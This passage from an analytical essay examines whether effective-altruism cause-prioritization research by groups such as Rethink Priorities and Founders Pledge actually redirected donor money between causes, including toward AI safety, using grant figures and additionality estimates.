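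In one reply, a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute agreed that there was too little of this work but thought Hilton was partly looking for the wrong thing. The researcher argued that people who list causes and add up the consequences soon find that everything affects everything else. In the researcher's view, it is better to build a simple model of the world and see how it changes when resources are moved around, as climate economists do. The result may not look like a ranking of causes.

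Another commenter cited AI Impacts, a group that set out to compare AI with other causes but found so little to build on that it first had to study how fast AI was likely to develop. This supports the view that the research was missing because it is hard. It also suggests that some work within a single cause is necessary before causes can be compared, which can't be seen by counting job descriptions.

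A member of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, said that new projects have trouble getting funded because funders want to see support from established organizations, which would already be doing the work if they thought it important. Someone who had helped set up the Global Priorities Institute found this too pessimistic. That person said Open Philanthropy had taken a long time to decide on funding, but its questions had improved the plan.

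80,000 Hours largely agreed with Hilton about the need for priorities research. Its article *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important*, published the same month, gave reasons that included AI safety having caught on while priorities research had not, and very short AI timelines having come to seem less likely. Very short timelines have since come to seem more likely, which makes the later decision to concentrate on AI easier to understand, because a person who expects dangerous AI within a few years has less time to benefit from a better ranking of causes.

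### Money advised and money redirected

Research groups often describe their influence in dollars, but the figures count different things. Suppose a founder plans to give $1 million to a tree-planting charity and asks for advice. If she still gives it to that charity, the adviser has advised on $1 million without changing where it goes. If she gives it to a geothermal campaign instead, the adviser has redirected $1 million within one cause. The money moves between causes only if she switches to something like hen welfare or AI safety.

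The strongest evidence that this research changed a decision comes from Family Empowerment Media, a charity that asked Rethink Priorities to check its analysis of a possible new area of work. The charity said the advice directly affected its decision. Rethink Priorities also reports that its talks with European animal groups shaped how those groups allocated over $1 million, though this is its own account. GiveWell's use of the report on double-counted lives is well documented, but the research mostly confirmed what GiveWell already believed. Each case falls within a single cause.

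Large funders have been vaguer about what the research changed. Open Philanthropy said it gave $670,000 because the work would "help inform" its choice of causes within global health and wellbeing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — General and Research Support (2023)*. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Farm Animal Welfare Research Support (2023)* reports that Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for funding $3.25 million of research on farm animals. These statements show that a well-informed funder expected the research to be useful, but not that it changed a grant.

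Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that its research that year directly informed over $10 million in grants by other organizations, roughly as much as it spent. "Informed" could mean anything from being cited in a footnote to reversing a decision. If the research changed where a tenth of that money went, it redirected $1 million at a cost of about $11 million, and each redirected dollar would have to do about $11 worth of extra good to cover the cost. That is possible if grant options differ in value as much as these groups believe. Rethink Priorities also suspected that its estimate missed some of its influence, and it spent part of its budget on work that was never meant to change a grant.

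Outsiders can't check the tally because a little over half of the research was not public. Rethink Priorities has admitted that it put too little into measuring its influence in its early years and then shared less of its internal tracking than it had planned. It hired an analyst to work on the problem. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) reports that it was still developing an evaluation system, with results due in 2026.

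Charity Entrepreneurship's work is easier to evaluate because a charity's effects can be measured more directly than a report's. But its count of more than 50 launches measures activity, not how much good the charities did. Suppose that five of 50 equally large charities do ten times as much good per dollar as their donors' next-best option, and the other 45 do half as much. Together, the 50 charities do 1.45 times as much good per dollar as the alternative, but counting only the five successes would give a figure of ten. A fair test would include the failures and estimate what the founders would otherwise have done. Even an excellent result would not show that money had moved between causes, since Charity Entrepreneurship picks its causes before it picks its charities.

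According to *Support our mission*, Founders Pledge took in $359 million in contributions in 2025 and made $297 million in grants. Its own high-impact recommendations received $193 million, a little under half of what GiveWell directed that year. The $193 million better reflects the influence of its research, because members chose where to send the rest for other reasons, but it still includes gifts that members would have made without any advice.

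Organizations that raise money for effective charities usually estimate additionality by asking donors what they would have done otherwise. In 2026 Rethink Priorities put such estimates from 22 of these organizations on a common basis. It attributed about 60 percent of the apparent difference among those with roughly similar surveys to method rather than to the donors. So if one group reports that 80 percent of its money is additional and another reports 30 percent, about 30 points of that 50-point gap may come from how they asked and calculated. Applied to the $193 million, those shares would give $154 million and $58 million in additional money.

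Neither figure would show how much money moved from one cause to another. Founders Pledge does not divide the total by cause, and many of its members already want to give to climate when they join. In 2025, its catastrophic risks fund granted $990,000 to projects mainly about AI, about half a percent of the $193 million, although members can also give to AI charities directly.

### Did the research move money toward AI?

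AI safety receives much more money than it did when these groups began, and most of it comes from one funder. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, used a public database to estimate Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

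The first figure is 58 percent of the total. In 2018, the funder's staff already expected to recommend at least half of the money for the long-term future. Cotra's report on AI timelines came out in 2020 and Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model in 2023, so neither can explain the original plan. They could still have affected how much of the long-term share went to AI rather than pandemics.

Jacobin instead explains AI safety grants as support for a close-knit community of researchers and activists. It argues that the field fails the funder's own tests because it is neither tractable nor neglected, and cites Anthropic's value of around $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut. But a company's market value is a poor measure of neglect because it doesn't show how much is spent on safety. Tuna's reliance on trusted colleagues and Grace's early doubts about the movement's agreement make the social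 explanation harder to dismiss. Still, trust in well-informed colleagues would look much the same to an outsider if those colleagues were right.

The smaller groups probably did not cause the shift. The Global Priorities Project's calculator left users to supply the key guesses, and Charity Entrepreneurship did not work on AI at all. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* describes Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk, but Founders Pledge's 2019 recommendations drew on research by Open Philanthropy's staff, so in that case the funder influenced the adviser. Rethink Priorities' models mostly weakened the argument for putting AI first, while funding moved toward AI.

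Rethink Priorities' clearest contribution to AI work was practical. It sponsored outside AI projects and spent 23 percent of its own 2023 budget on AI.

The obvious alternative explanation is that AI systems improved quickly in the same years. Berger cited better models as one reason safety research could absorb more money. A funder who had never read a report on cause prioritization might have reacted the same way.

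To separate these influences, a funder could ask its staff to write down how they plan to divide the budget among causes, and why, before a report comes out and again soon afterwards. If the share for AI rose from 50 to 55 percent of an $800 million budget, the report would have moved at most $40 million, and less if a striking new AI model released that month had also influenced the staff. New programs would be a good place to try this. Coefficient Giving added three of its 12 focus areas in a single year, and it could have used this method for each decision. For a stronger test, an adviser with many clients could show a cross-cause comparison to a random half of them.

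The Cross-Cause Fund divided its $700,000 among causes according to a published split. How much this changed depends on where its donors would otherwise have given. Under the shares set at launch, a donor who would have given everything to bednets moved about a third of the money to preventing catastrophes, and one who would have given everything to AI safety moved most of it to other causes.
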